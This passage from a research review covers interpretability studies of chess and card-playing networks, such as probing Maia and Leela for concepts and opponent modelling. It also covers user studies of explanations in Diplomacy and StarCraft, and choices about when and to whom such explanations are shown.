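In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues asked why Maia-2 plays worse when set to a low rating. They used positions in which the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on its activations at every rating. The network therefore still encodes the threat when it predicts that a weak player will overlook it.

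Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Strengthening the internal features linked to the relevant concepts raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. So the activations contain enough information for much better moves than Maia-2 makes. But the new layer was trained on the correct moves, so this doesn't show where the original network goes wrong.

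The study always set the two ratings equal, so it can't show what Maia-2 does with information about the opponent. A researcher could test this by fixing the player's rating and changing only the opponent's. If the predicted moves changed, for example towards traps that only a weak opponent would fall into, the network would be using the opponent's rating.

Changing the skill setting can also shift the relevant computation to different layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the newer Maia-3, which has eight layers. Litman switched off its 128 attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for forks, moves that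 attack two pieces at once. Blunders also came to depend on deeper heads, even though the network favoured them less at higher ratings. A researcher who finds a concept in a layer at one rating but not at another should therefore check other layers before concluding that it has disappeared.

Earlier work looked for a network's own estimate of a player's skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used a language model trained on records of chess games. A probe on the model's activations between turns 25 and 35 distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. The researchers had first tried to predict the exact rating, but even the untrained network's probe was off by only 215 points on average. Many players had similar ratings, so even a poor method could have a low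 error, and the researchers had to choose a task on which the baseline could fail.

Card games allow a more direct test, because the researcher can look up the opponent's hidden hand. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards and tries to form sequences and sets. A probe on the network's activations picked the 13 cards most likely to be in the opponent's hand and found 47.2% of the actual hand, or about six cards. A card-counting baseline found 37.3%, or about five.

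Mohan concludes that the network models the opponent's hand, but the baseline was weak. It treated all cards that could be in the hand as equally likely, even though players can see some of the cards their opponent picks up. The probe might have learned only from these pickups and the opponent's discards, which the network receives as inputs. A control like the one Sobotka and colleagues ran in matrix games would test this, and steering would test whether the network's estimate of the hand affects play.

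In chess, nothing is hidden, and the opponent's next move is the main thing to predict. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for signs of this prediction in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. They broke its computation into simpler features and used rules to check what the features meant. One feature seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. When it was active, such a threat existed 67% of the time, but it was active for only 10% of these threats. Its label is therefore often right, but the feature's inactivity is only weak evidence that the opponent has no such threat.

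They also studied a position in which Leela gave a checkmating move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that put too much weight on defence. *Chessformer* (2026) similarly found features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins and mark the squares involved. Such features describe threats on the board, but not what a particular opponent will do.

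Other studies of Leela found signs that it anticipates replies. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues showed that its activations contain the player's move after next, which depends on the opponent's reply. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines of play.

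But Leela doesn't always act on this information. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer would have chosen. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer found the winning move and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The activations still contained the later moves of the winning line. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An explanation of the unsteered network based on its middle layers would have described an attack that Leela didn't play.

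Leela learned by playing against itself, so it probably anticipates the reply of a strong player in general. To test whether a network adapts to a particular opponent, a researcher has to keep the position fixed and change the opponent, which is possible only if the network receives information about who it is playing.

Probes can also describe a whole strategy. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) condenses each strategy into a list of numbers. It then tests whether linear probes can predict from these numbers how two strategies will do against each other and how much a best-responding opponent would win. A probe that predicted the best responder's winnings well would give a researcher a quick first estimate of a strategy's exploitability.

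### Explanations for human players

A researcher can work with probabilities and activations, but a player usually wants to know what the others will do and whose side they are on. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed explanations for games that mix cooperation and competition. Their main example was Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe and all move at the same time. They explained a proposed move in three ways:

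- They showed the moves that the other players would most probably make.
- They showed how well each player could expect to do if the move went ahead.
- They simulated many versions of the next turn and measured whether pairs of players tended to do well together. A positive correlation suggests that two players are natural allies, and a negative one that they are enemies.

In one example, Austria helps Turkey defend Constantinople against Italy and attacks Venice. The explanation shows that Austria and Italy have opposed interests, and that the move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy.

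Orner and colleagues tested the explanations on 23 Diplomacy players. Each player rated a better and a worse strategy before and after reading an explanation. The table shows how many changed their ratings in the intended direction.

| Explanation | More willing to choose the better strategy | Less willing to choose the worse strategy | Reported better understanding of effects on friends and enemies |
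|---|---|---|---|
| Probable moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Expected results and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 41% |

Only the 23% could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 33 people judged messages in a game where three suspects talk in private and then accuse or clear one another. After the explanation, 73% of answers moved towards the better message and 5% moved away from it.

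These results show that people follow such explanations. They are weaker evidence that people understand them, because an explanation that gives the expected results nearly gives away which strategy to choose. No group read a wrong or irrelevant explanation, and the participants did not continue playing, so we don't know whether they would have won more.

The explanations also relied on an unusually good opponent model, because the simulations used the same programs that controlled the other players. Even using the same program can go wrong with language models. When Orner and colleagues had GPT-4 always choose its most likely next word, it sometimes produced an outcome that was improbable under its normal, more random settings. They left probable moves out of the second study partly for this reason.

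Telling people about an AI opponent can also change how fair they think it is and how much they trust it. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, had 32 people play the strategy game StarCraft II and told some of them that their opponent had superhuman abilities. This disclosed the AI's skill, not its view of the player. On a scale from 1 to 5, novices who knew rated the superhuman AI's fairness at 2.20, compared with 3.50 for novices who didn't, but they trusted it more (4.80 compared with 3.50). Intermediate players and experts who knew also rated it less fair, but experts trusted it more while intermediate players trusted it less.

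With three conditions and three levels of skill, each group had fewer than four people on average, so any of these differences could be chance. Most of the study's statistics come from simulated players, which a language model generated from descriptions of their skill and habits. The simulated players rated the AI as much fairer when they knew about its abilities, while the real players tended to rate it as less fair. Researchers should therefore test an explanation on real people to learn how people will react to it.

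### Who sees the explanation, and when

During a match, it is safest to show the explanation only to an overseer, such as a researcher or referee, who can stop the match if something goes wrong. The opponent learns nothing from the explanation as long as the channel stays private, but even a moderate risk of a leak can remove the advantage of exploiting an opponent. If the overseer passes advice back to the player, the test no longer measures the player alone.

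Publishing after the match lets opponents and spectators check the explanation against the play, but by then it is too late to intervene. It can also lose the player points if the same players meet again. A seeker that plays ten matches of 50 rounds against the 0.7 hider can expect to win 200 points if it keeps its notes private and the hider never changes. If it publishes them after the first match and the hider starts tossing a coin, it can expect only 20. Publishing after the tenth match loses it no points in this series, although it may still help future opponents.

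If forecasts are published only after the round, readers may doubt that the player made them in advance. The researcher can settle this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast before the round and the forecast itself afterwards. A changed forecast would no longer match its fingerprint. The researcher needs to attach a long random string to each forecast before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an opponent could try every likely forecast until one matched.

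Showing the explanation to everyone during play is the most open option. In a zero-sum game, this hurts the AI player unless it stays close to equilibrium and keeps its cards and random draws hidden. When players want to coordinate, they may all benefit.

Human opponents may also respond to an explanation by giving up on winning. Chua and colleagues describe experienced players who took the disclosure to mean that they couldn't win and tried only to delay defeat. If a live explanation has the same effect, the AI's payoff will rise because its opponents have stopped trying to win, and the researcher may mistake this for a benefit of the explanation. Asking players after each match what they were trying to achieve would help the researcher avoid this mistake.
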